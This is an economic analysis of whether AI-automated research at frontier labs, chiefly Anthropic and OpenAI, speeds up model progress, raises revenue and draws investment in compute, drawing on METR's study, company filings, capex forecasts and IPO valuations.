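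AI-assisted research uses a lot of compute even when people direct it. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI, which said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Partial automation already gives laboratories a reason to want more chips, whether or not investors are aware of it.

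### The overall pace of progress

Making a laboratory's researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up improvements to its models by a smaller factor, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, a 2.5-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold gain in labour.

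Anthropic's public statements in 2026 are consistent with a gain of about that size. In the system card for Mythos Preview, published in April, the company described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In an August risk report, it said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic again found no sustained doubling in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and it reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5.

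On 5 November, METR published the first detailed outside estimate. Its staff had worked at Anthropic since August, with access to training data, compute figures, results from unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes data on newer, unreleased models.

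METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, but is very unsure of that share. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range for the acceleration, the same share would mean about 1.2 or 2.6 times as fast. The central figure of 1.8 is close to the 1.7 implied by Kwa's estimate, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods use different data. METR's figure is also several months more recent, and researchers' productivity has probably risen since Kwa's calculation.

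METR's estimate relies on an index of benchmark results, and measuring an acceleration this way requires choosing when it began. An earlier forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, shows how much the result can depend on that choice. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. By the time of Mythos Preview, its growth rate had risen 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, because nearly all the extra improvement then fell within two months. By November, METR had more data and estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

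The doubling may be an overestimate, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI is improving fastest, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could also rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

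The finding is still a significant update. After Mythos Preview appeared, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's central estimate suggests that AI has now greatly sped up progress at one leading laboratory. No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

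### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A laboratory can double its pace of work and then get no faster. Investors who hope that today's gains will lead to much larger ones therefore have reason to care whether the research loop can sustain itself. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues found the loop too weak to do so. Each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, added about 9 per cent to research productivity, and the loop would need 15 per cent to sustain itself.

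The 15 per cent comes from two relationships. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both people and compute, have each roughly tripled every year, so in the long run each doubling of effort has come with a doubling of efficiency. Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher on the index, and the calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to make research at least twice as productive, which requires a productivity gain of about 15 per cent per point, continuously compounded.

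The 9 per cent figure is derived from Anthropic's staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If researchers have since become four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 per cent, because 1.09^16 is roughly four.

Both the actual gain and the threshold could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. Using Kwa's 2.5-fold gain instead of the survey's fourfold one lowers the actual gain to about 6 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. The surge in agents' use of compute at OpenAI suggests that the threshold could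 instead be higher. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, laboratories are getting less progress from each unit of effort than the calculation assumes.

The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to writing most of Anthropic's code. Recent points have probably added more than early ones, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. In a research note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An investor could reasonably conclude from the calibration that AI research has probably not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration, but not that it is far from reaching it.

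### What outside investors can check

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown policy centre CSET, says public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The table shows how much of each main Anthropic figure an ordinary outside investor could verify.

| Measure | Gain | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training code after Claude has rewritten it | 52-fold | Similar tests on released models |
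| Code merged per engineer | 8-fold | Nothing directly |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output | 4-fold | Nothing directly |
| Researchers' productivity, as estimated by Kwa | About 2.5-fold | The calculation, but not the code behind it |
| Pace of model improvement, as estimated by METR | About 2-fold | Benchmark scores of released models |

METR's study is the best substitute for checking the figures yourself, because its staff saw the internal data. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published report, and METR says the company took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the acceleration would hurt Anthropic commercially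 and help other developers go faster. He accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check.

This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic is also preparing to go public, and investors may value a company more highly if they think its research is accelerating. METR says it is, and its word is much more credible than the company's own. But investors still can't examine the reasoning that attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

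Better evidence may be coming. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. Regular findings from such evaluators would let investors see whether the pace is still rising, which a single study can't show.

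Investors can watch benchmark scores and the price of compute for signs that AI research is accelerating. If it is, new models should outperform the old trend for several releases in a row, at more than one laboratory. Todd adds that compute should become more expensive if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, and he thought prices might already be rising. Neither signal would distinguish the effects of automated research from those of larger data centres, a difficulty Ball foresaw, and growing customer demand could also raise the price of compute.

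## Whether the gains turn into revenue

Spending has to grow roughly 2.3-fold a year to keep compute tripling every year, and revenue at the leading laboratories is growing faster than that. Much of this revenue comes from tools that automate coding, so customers will pay for partial automation. It is harder to tell whether faster research inside a laboratory raises its sales. Better algorithms make AI cheaper as well as more capable, and competition can force a laboratory to pass the savings on to customers, leaving it less to spend on chips.

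### Revenue and run rates

Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to rely on revenue run rates that the companies chose to announce or that unnamed people gave to journalists. Audited annual accounts are now available for one laboratory, Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A company must publish this form, including the audited accounts, before it sells shares to the American public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* gives Anthropic's annual revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025.

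The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited. Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment in detail. The table's figure for late 2025 is the annual total minus the earlier quarters.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
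| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, but only to its pace of late 2025. Revenue is still growing 47 per cent a quarter, or about 4.6-fold a year, which is twice as fast as spending must grow to keep compute tripling.

The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, in The Straits Times, attributes the third-quarter total to one unnamed person, who said revenue had risen nearly 50 per cent in a quarter and almost threefold in a year. Executives had given the numbers to investors on 10 November, and OpenAI declined to comment.

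Reports of OpenAI's run rate conflicted for several weeks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* had it nearing $50 billion that month, and that Bloomberg said OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI has since told investors that it ended September at roughly $50 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. The lower figure fits the quarter's sales of $10 billion, which average out at $40 billion a year. With growth of 50 per cent a quarter, the rate would have reached about $49 billion by the end of September.

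The run rates Anthropic announces are also close to its annualised quarterly revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate as $47 billion in late May, and annualised revenue for that quarter was $46 billion. In August, Reuters cited an unnamed source for a run rate above $65 billion, close to the third quarter's annualised $68 billion.

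Together, the two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly 5.5 times as much as a year earlier. That growth matches Todd's estimate for frontier AI revenue so far in 2026.

Adding the two totals is a little misleading, because the companies have counted revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20. A laboratory that reports gross revenue records $100 in sales and $20 in costs, while one that reports net revenue records $80 in sales. Anthropic reports gross revenue, which Futurum Group thinks makes it look larger than companies that report net. The difference distorts growth rates less than totals, as long as cloud companies handle a steady share of sales.

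Analysts disagree about why Anthropic's growth slowed, and their explanations have different implications for the investment loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames weak products and competition, because users disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. In that case, some spending moved between laboratories without reducing the total. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tool and other products is nearing saturation, which would weaken the revenue channel itself. Anthropic says customers want more than its chips can supply, in which case buying more chips would raise sales.

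Competition with OpenAI can't explain all of the slowdown, because the two companies' combined revenue also grew more slowly. It grew by about 47 per cent in the third quarter, compared with at least 60 per cent in the second. The second-quarter figure assumes that OpenAI's revenue, which was about $6.7 billion, had not fallen from the first quarter. One quarter of data is not enough to distinguish saturation from a shortage of chips, and Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expects growth to pick up again before the end of the year.

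### What coding tools earn

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software, is the product most similar to the tools a laboratory uses to partly automate its own research. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest cause of the company's growth. Claude Code's revenue run rate had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, and PitchBook (2026) credits it with 54 per cent of the business market for coding tools. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the tool helped Anthropic's sales overtake OpenAI's in 2026.

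Claude Code still accounted for a minority of Anthropic's sales in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company's annualised revenue more than tripled from February to late May, reaching $47 billion. February's figure was therefore below $16 billion, and Claude Code brought in at least a sixth of it. Coding as a whole presumably accounted for more, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools.

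If Claude Code had kept its one-sixth share of Anthropic's sales, it would have been bringing in about $11 billion a year by the third quarter, or $34 billion if its share had grown to half. Even the larger sum is only about a twentieth of the $725 billion that the four big technology companies plan to spend this year. Coding tools alone can't pay for a build-out on that scale, so AI would also have to earn a great deal from other kinds of work.

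### Automation inside the laboratory

Anthropic earns no revenue when its staff use Claude for their own research, but it has estimated what this use would cost at its normal prices. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this value first exceeded the company's monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

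Internal use leaves less capacity to sell, because research and customers use the same chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.4 billion went on serving paying customers, at most $0.6 billion on free access, and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Customers want more than Anthropic can supply, so it could have sold some of the capacity it used internally. It presumably expects the research to earn more later than those sales would have earned now.

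Research can reach customers quickly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports from the filing that models released in the six months to the end of September earned over 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue. A laboratory that finishes its next model three months early can start selling it three months early, and customers will probably switch to it soon after. The figure also implies that a laboratory has to keep producing better models just to maintain its existing sales.

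So far, sales have not followed internal automation closely. Rai reports that Anthropic's engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company had earlier reported an eightfold increase for the typical engineer in the second quarter. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a few very heavy users can raise an average, but code output evidently grew very fast in the quarter when revenue growth slowed. Some of that code may improve products that Anthropic has yet to release.

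Anthropic also points to its revenue per employee, which rose up to 17-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, as headcount grew more than fivefold and quarterly revenue grew 86-fold. The company attributes the rise partly to staff using Claude. But it can sell a model to ten times as many customers without hiring ten times as many researchers, so revenue per employee would have risen a lot anyway.

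### What customers get for their money

Most of Anthropic's recent growth has come from existing customers spending more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that the company's "net revenue retention" of about 900 per cent means that a group of customers that spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900, even after counting those who left. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. OnlyCFO warns that a few companies with enormous increases can dominate an average like this and conceal how the typical customer behaves.

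The number of firms that use AI is growing much more slowly. Their share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same question in the US Census Bureau's business survey, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. That is a pace of about a third a year. Nearly four-fifths of firms do not yet use AI, so the market has plenty of room to expand, but for now its growth depends heavily on existing customers spending more.

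Those firms have gained less from AI than the growth in their spending suggests. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

McKinsey's figure counts companies that report any effect, so it would not change if companies already benefiting from AI started to benefit much more. Profits may also take a year or two to respond while firms reorganise their work. Still, the pattern fits Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that companies already struggle to show the total cost of AI, and that this cost is changing faster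 than they can explain AI's value.

Customers' returns will matter more as their AI bills grow. Suppose a firm spends $2,000 a year on AI for a programmer who costs it $200,000. The firm breaks even if AI makes the programmer 1 per cent more productive. If the bill rises ninefold to $18,000, breaking even requires a 9 per cent gain, and if it rises ninefold again to $162,000, an 81 per cent gain. A finance director might approve the first increase as an experiment, but is likely to cap spending before the second unless the firm can measure the benefit.

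Some of today's revenue therefore depends on expectations, much as investment does. Customers who buy AI because they expect it to become useful can cut their spending if the benefits don't arrive. The laboratories would then lose revenue and investors' confidence at the same time.

### Falling prices and the elasticity of demand

Better research makes a given level of AI capability cheaper. Whether customers then spend more or less in total depends on the elasticity of demand, here the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the price is multiplied by p and the elasticity is ε, then:

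total spending is multiplied by p^(1 − ε)

When the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, customers use about 2.8 times as much and spend 1.4 times as much. When the elasticity is 0.6, they use 1.5 times as much and spend about 0.76 times as much. An elasticity of 1 leaves spending unchanged.

80,000 Hours notes that better algorithms usually make models cheaper to run as well as to train. It estimates a tenfold efficiency gain every two years, so prices would fall sharply if laboratories passed the whole saving on to customers.

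| Elasticity of demand | Spending after the price halves | Spending after a tenfold fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.76 times | 0.40 times |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |

If the price falls in proportion to the compute each answer takes, the same factors apply to the number of chips needed to serve customers. With an elasticity of 0.6, better algorithms alone would reduce the demand for chips.

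Prices are falling. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Claude Fable 5.1 costs about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical work. Both savings came from a lower price and greater efficiency. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in October, a model for high-volume tasks such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models. A customer who switched to a model at half the price would have to use it twice as much to bring OpenAI the same revenue.

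Anthropic's accounts show that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the old prices, third-quarter use would have brought in about $17.6 billion, so prices fell by roughly 3.4 per cent on average. Measured at those old prices, customers increased their use by about $6 billion. The price cuts paid for themselves if they caused at least a tenth of that increase.

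These numbers are not enough to estimate the elasticity of demand, because models also improved during the quarter and more firms adopted them. Attributing all of the extra use to lower prices would imply an elasticity of about 12, which is implausibly high. A better estimate would need a price cut on a model that otherwise stayed the same, with enough spare chips to meet any extra demand.

Low elasticity of demand is less of a threat to revenue because customers prefer new models. A firm that can buy last year's capability for a third of the price may instead spend the same money on a model that can do more. This appears to be common, given how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent releases. Total spending can then keep rising even if customers have little use for more of the old capability. But the laboratories must keep finding improvements that customers value, and narrow progress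 in algorithms would not supply them.

The chip shortage also postpones the problem. While customers wait for capacity, a laboratory that halves the compute it uses per answer can sell twice as many answers without lowering its price. The price elasticity of demand starts to matter once supply catches up with demand at the current price. If a lot of new capacity arrives before 2030, as companies plan, supply could catch up at about the time when keeping compute growth on trend becomes most expensive.

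### Margins and competition

Anthropic currently keeps most of the difference between what customers pay and the cost of serving them. Tom's Hardware calculates that 85 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 remained after serving costs, up from 12 per cent a year earlier. It kept 66 per cent after also paying for marketing and fees to cloud companies and other partners. Anthropic brought in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on all types of compute in the second quarter, up from $0.40 in early 2025.

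The 85 per cent margin excludes the cost of developing models. This is a serious omission because most revenue comes from models less than about six months old, whereas a conventional software company can sell a product for years after writing it. As an illustration, OnlyCFO counts half of research and development as a cost of sales, which lowers the margin to about 55.5 per cent. Counting all of it would lower the margin to about 26 per cent.

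In the investment loop, though, part of the revenue is meant to pay for research. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent about $55 of every $100 it received from customers on compute, including $15 to serve those customers and at least $36 for training, research and internal use. High margins make the latter spending possible.

Competition could shrink the gain. Because serving costs are already low, a discovery that halved them would save Anthropic only about $7 on each $100 of sales. A rival willing to accept lower margins could force Anthropic to cut prices by much more than that. If several laboratories use AI to speed up their research equally, each may have to match the others' better and cheaper models, and customers would receive most of the benefit. A laboratory is more likely to keep the gain if only its own research speeds up.

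Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any company with suitable chips can run them without paying the developer for each answer. A laboratory can then charge a large premium only for abilities that open models don't yet have, and that lead can be brief. 80,000 Hours reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reproduced many of the results of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months. Western AI shares fell briefly because DeepSeek's efficiency alarmed investors, although its V3 model was roughly in line with the existing trend in efficiency.

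Gains that pass to customers can still increase demand for compute, because customers may spend some of their higher profits on AI. But customers can also pay those profits out to shareholders, whereas a frontier laboratory spends a large part of its revenue directly on compute. Competition therefore probably weakens the revenue channel but does not eliminate it.

The accounts show early signs of this pressure. The Straits Times credits "aggressive price cuts" for part of OpenAI's recovery. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 per cent in the third quarter, according to Nolan. Price cuts were only a small part of the reason. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, paying much more than it does under long contracts, and made an operating loss of $567 million. A shortage of chips raises a laboratory's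 costs as well as the prices it can charge.

Anthropic's revenue also has to grow substantially to cover the computing capacity it has already ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, about one and a half times the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would pass that sum early in 2027, though the company would have other costs to cover too.

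OpenAI is much further from funding itself. PYMNTS reports that its adjusted operating margin improved from minus 150 to minus 109 per cent in the third quarter, so it still spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Even so, its quarterly operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, and it needs investors to cover the shortfall.

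## Whether investors respond with more capital

Technology companies and investors have put more money into AI in 2026 than in any earlier year. Most of the increase seems to come from plans made before this year's automation gains, or from sales to customers. There is much less evidence that faster AI research attracts capital by itself. The spending forecast for 2027 is also too low to keep compute purchases tripling.

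### What the cloud companies plan to spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 and $250 billion in 2024. Their spending grew about 1.6-fold in 2025 and should grow about 1.8-fold in 2026.

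In January, before most of this year's automation gains, the companies were already planning to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, about 1.6 times the 2025 total. By July they had raised their plans by about 14 per cent, which equals about two months of growth at 2.3-fold a year. Over roughly the same months, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent to about a quarter.

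Even that increase may have had other causes. Cloud customers wanted more capacity than the companies could supply, and components became more expensive, which raises spending without adding compute. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expects higher memory and storage costs to add to spending in early 2027.

Companies can't change much of a year's construction once the year has begun, so their plans for 2027 are a better test. So far they have mostly described these plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. The table compares three outside forecasts with the growth that tripling compute would require. Growth in the second and third rows is relative to the roughly $800 billion that the five largest cloud companies are on course to spend in 2026, which assumes that the forecasts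 cover the same five.

| Source of forecast | Capex in 2027 | Growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, four companies | About $1.0 trillion | 1.4-fold |
| Bank of America, largest cloud companies | $1.16 trillion | 1.5-fold |
| Colette Kress of Nvidia, five companies | $1.3 trillion | 1.6-fold |
| Needed to triple purchases if chips improve 1.6-fold | – | 1.9-fold |
| Needed to triple purchases if chips improve 1.3-fold | – | 2.3-fold |

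The Bank of America estimate comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The investor article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) reports the forecast Kress made in August, before she became Nvidia's interim chief executive. Kress has a reason to be optimistic because Nvidia sells the chips, but even her figure is below what tripling requires.

The forecasts could be too low. If the companies spent 14 per cent more than Kress expects, growth would be about 1.85-fold, nearly enough if chips improve quickly. Other buyers are also increasing their spending faster. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Adding SpaceX to Fitzgerald's four companies would raise their combined growth from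 about 1.4-fold to nearly 1.6-fold.

### Why executives say they are spending

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defends his company's budget by saying that he expects its cloud business to grow more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary computing. Fitzgerald found no mentions of "superintelligence" on the October earnings calls of Amazon and Alphabet. Counting mentions is a crude measure, because executives may talk to shareholders about cloud sales while privately expecting much more from AI. But if they think automated research justifies their budgets, they are not using that argument to persuade investors.

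Meta's spending fits the argument for a later slowdown more closely. Its AI model, Muse, takes a lot of compute to run, but the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If progress continues for several more years, Meta expects the model to become highly profitable. Meta is therefore spending partly because it expects better algorithms. It did not attribute the expected improvement to AI doing the research.

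Microsoft has been moving its spending towards assets that can earn money soon. About 75 per cent of its capital spending in the latest quarter went on short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded supply. A company preparing for much more capable AI in the 2030s would presumably also spend on buildings and power, though Microsoft may be filling buildings it has already paid for.

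AI laboratories have a more direct interest in automated research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", with AI building better AI, and a claim that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is his interpretation, and he follows AI risk closely enough to be looking for such passages. If he is right, Anthropic is buying compute partly to automate AI research, as the argument predicts. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres give a different reason for their spending, although some of their orders come from laboratories like Anthropic.

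### What Anthropic ordered, and when

Anthropic's contracts show when it placed orders relative to the growth of its sales. Its annualised revenue was about $14 billion in February 2026, when its coding tool was already earning $2.5 billion a year. In April it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. By late May its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, and between May and October it signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX.

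Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX grew quickly. SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement for $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By October, Anthropic expected to pay up to $120.5 billion in total, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That monthly rate comes to about $37 billion a year, more than three times the average annual minimum in the Amazon deal.

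The order of events suggests that the revenue channel is working. Sales of coding tools rose, customers wanted more than Anthropic could serve, and the company then ordered more compute. Particle News' *anthropic files confidential s 1 as it eyes a possible ipo* also attributes the spring deals to customer demand. But the same chips can run customers' requests or Anthropic's research, so the contracts can't show how much capacity the company wanted for each.

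The orders also depend heavily on revenue that Anthropic doesn't have yet. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion, about nine times the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of that total. A *New York Times* tally cited by The Indian Express reaches $807 billion by including agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic would not have made these commitments unless it expected much higher sales, whether from its existing kinds of product or from models that automated research helps it build.

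Compute already in use shows much less of a response. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its improved revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The capacity it was using in the second quarter of 2026 would therefore have been ordered between late 2024 and mid-2025, when Claude was only beginning to write a substantial share of the company's code. With the same delay, capacity ordered in response to this year's gains would mostly arrive in 2027 and early 2028.

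OpenAI made its plans public earlier, so they are less useful for judging this year's gains. In November 2025 Sam Altman described commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company gave investors a target of roughly $600 billion in total compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the second is not necessarily a cut. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025. If $600 billion is the total for 2026 to 2030, annual spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year from that level, compared with 2.2-fold over the previous year. OpenAI therefore seemed to expect its spending to grow more slowly, although it may have become more ambitious since February.

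The plan also relies on outside money. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029.

### What share offerings reveal about expectations

Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever on 19 November 2026. The IPO and private sales of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised over $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The shares closed 17 per cent higher that day, even though the wider market fell more than 2 per cent, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

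Investors clearly want to own part of an AI laboratory. Dividing Anthropic's valuation by its revenue helps separate their response to sales from their response to expected progress. If faster research had greatly raised investors' hopes for later years, they should have been willing to pay more for each dollar of current sales.

| Date | Anthropic's value | Annualised revenue | Value per dollar of revenue |
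|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
| November 2026, IPO price | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $22 |
| November 2026, first-day close | $1.75 trillion | $68 billion | $26 |

Anthropic's value rose about fourfold between February and the IPO, but its revenue rose slightly more, so investors paid no more for each dollar of revenue than they had before Claude took over much of the company's research. On these figures, revenue growth alone can account for the increase in value.

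The table gives little support to the idea that visible automation has made investors value future progress much more highly, but it doesn't rule out an effect on expectations. Revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, which would normally make investors pay less for each dollar of sales. They may have held steady because they became more optimistic about the company's future research. However, the November revenue figure is an average for the third quarter, so current sales were probably higher and the true ratio somewhat lower.

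The IPO came two weeks after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had also warned in an amended prospectus that it might soon pass its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Some buyers may have been responding to this news. But the IPO valued the company at the bottom of the $1.5–2 trillion range that had circulated when it filed in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Technology shares had fallen since the filing and Anthropic had reported slower growth, so the price alone can't show the effect of METR's finding. Daily trading in the shares should make such effects easier to measure.

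Two investors cited AI products when explaining their interest in the IPO. Brad Gerstner, an early investor in Anthropic, called it one of the best ways to invest in AI applications and said his firm had cut its holdings in AI infrastructure. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors suggested the market was moving on from "compute at any cost". He now expects investors to judge AI by what that compute achieves. Moving money from infrastructure companies to a laboratory need not reduce construction, since the laboratory will spend much of it on compute. But the move suggests that investors want to see results before they pay for much more capacity.

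### Bets made before there is any revenue

Funding for start-ups with nothing to sell is clearer evidence, because investors can't be paying for current revenue. In January 2026, Ricursive Intelligence raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, within two months of its launch. Its founders, who had worked on AI chip design at Google, want AI to design better chips, which would train better AI. Their investors are betting on a version of the research loop that includes hardware.

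Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, although it had no product. Its stated aim is to build superintelligence safely. Its investors evidently value distant possibilities, but they may be backing Sutskever's reputation more than any gain they have seen in automated research.

Investors will sometimes pay for expected AI progress long before it earns any money, but the sums are very small compared with the cost of a worldwide build-out. Ricursive's $300 million would cover about four hours of spending by the four big technology companies at this year's rate.

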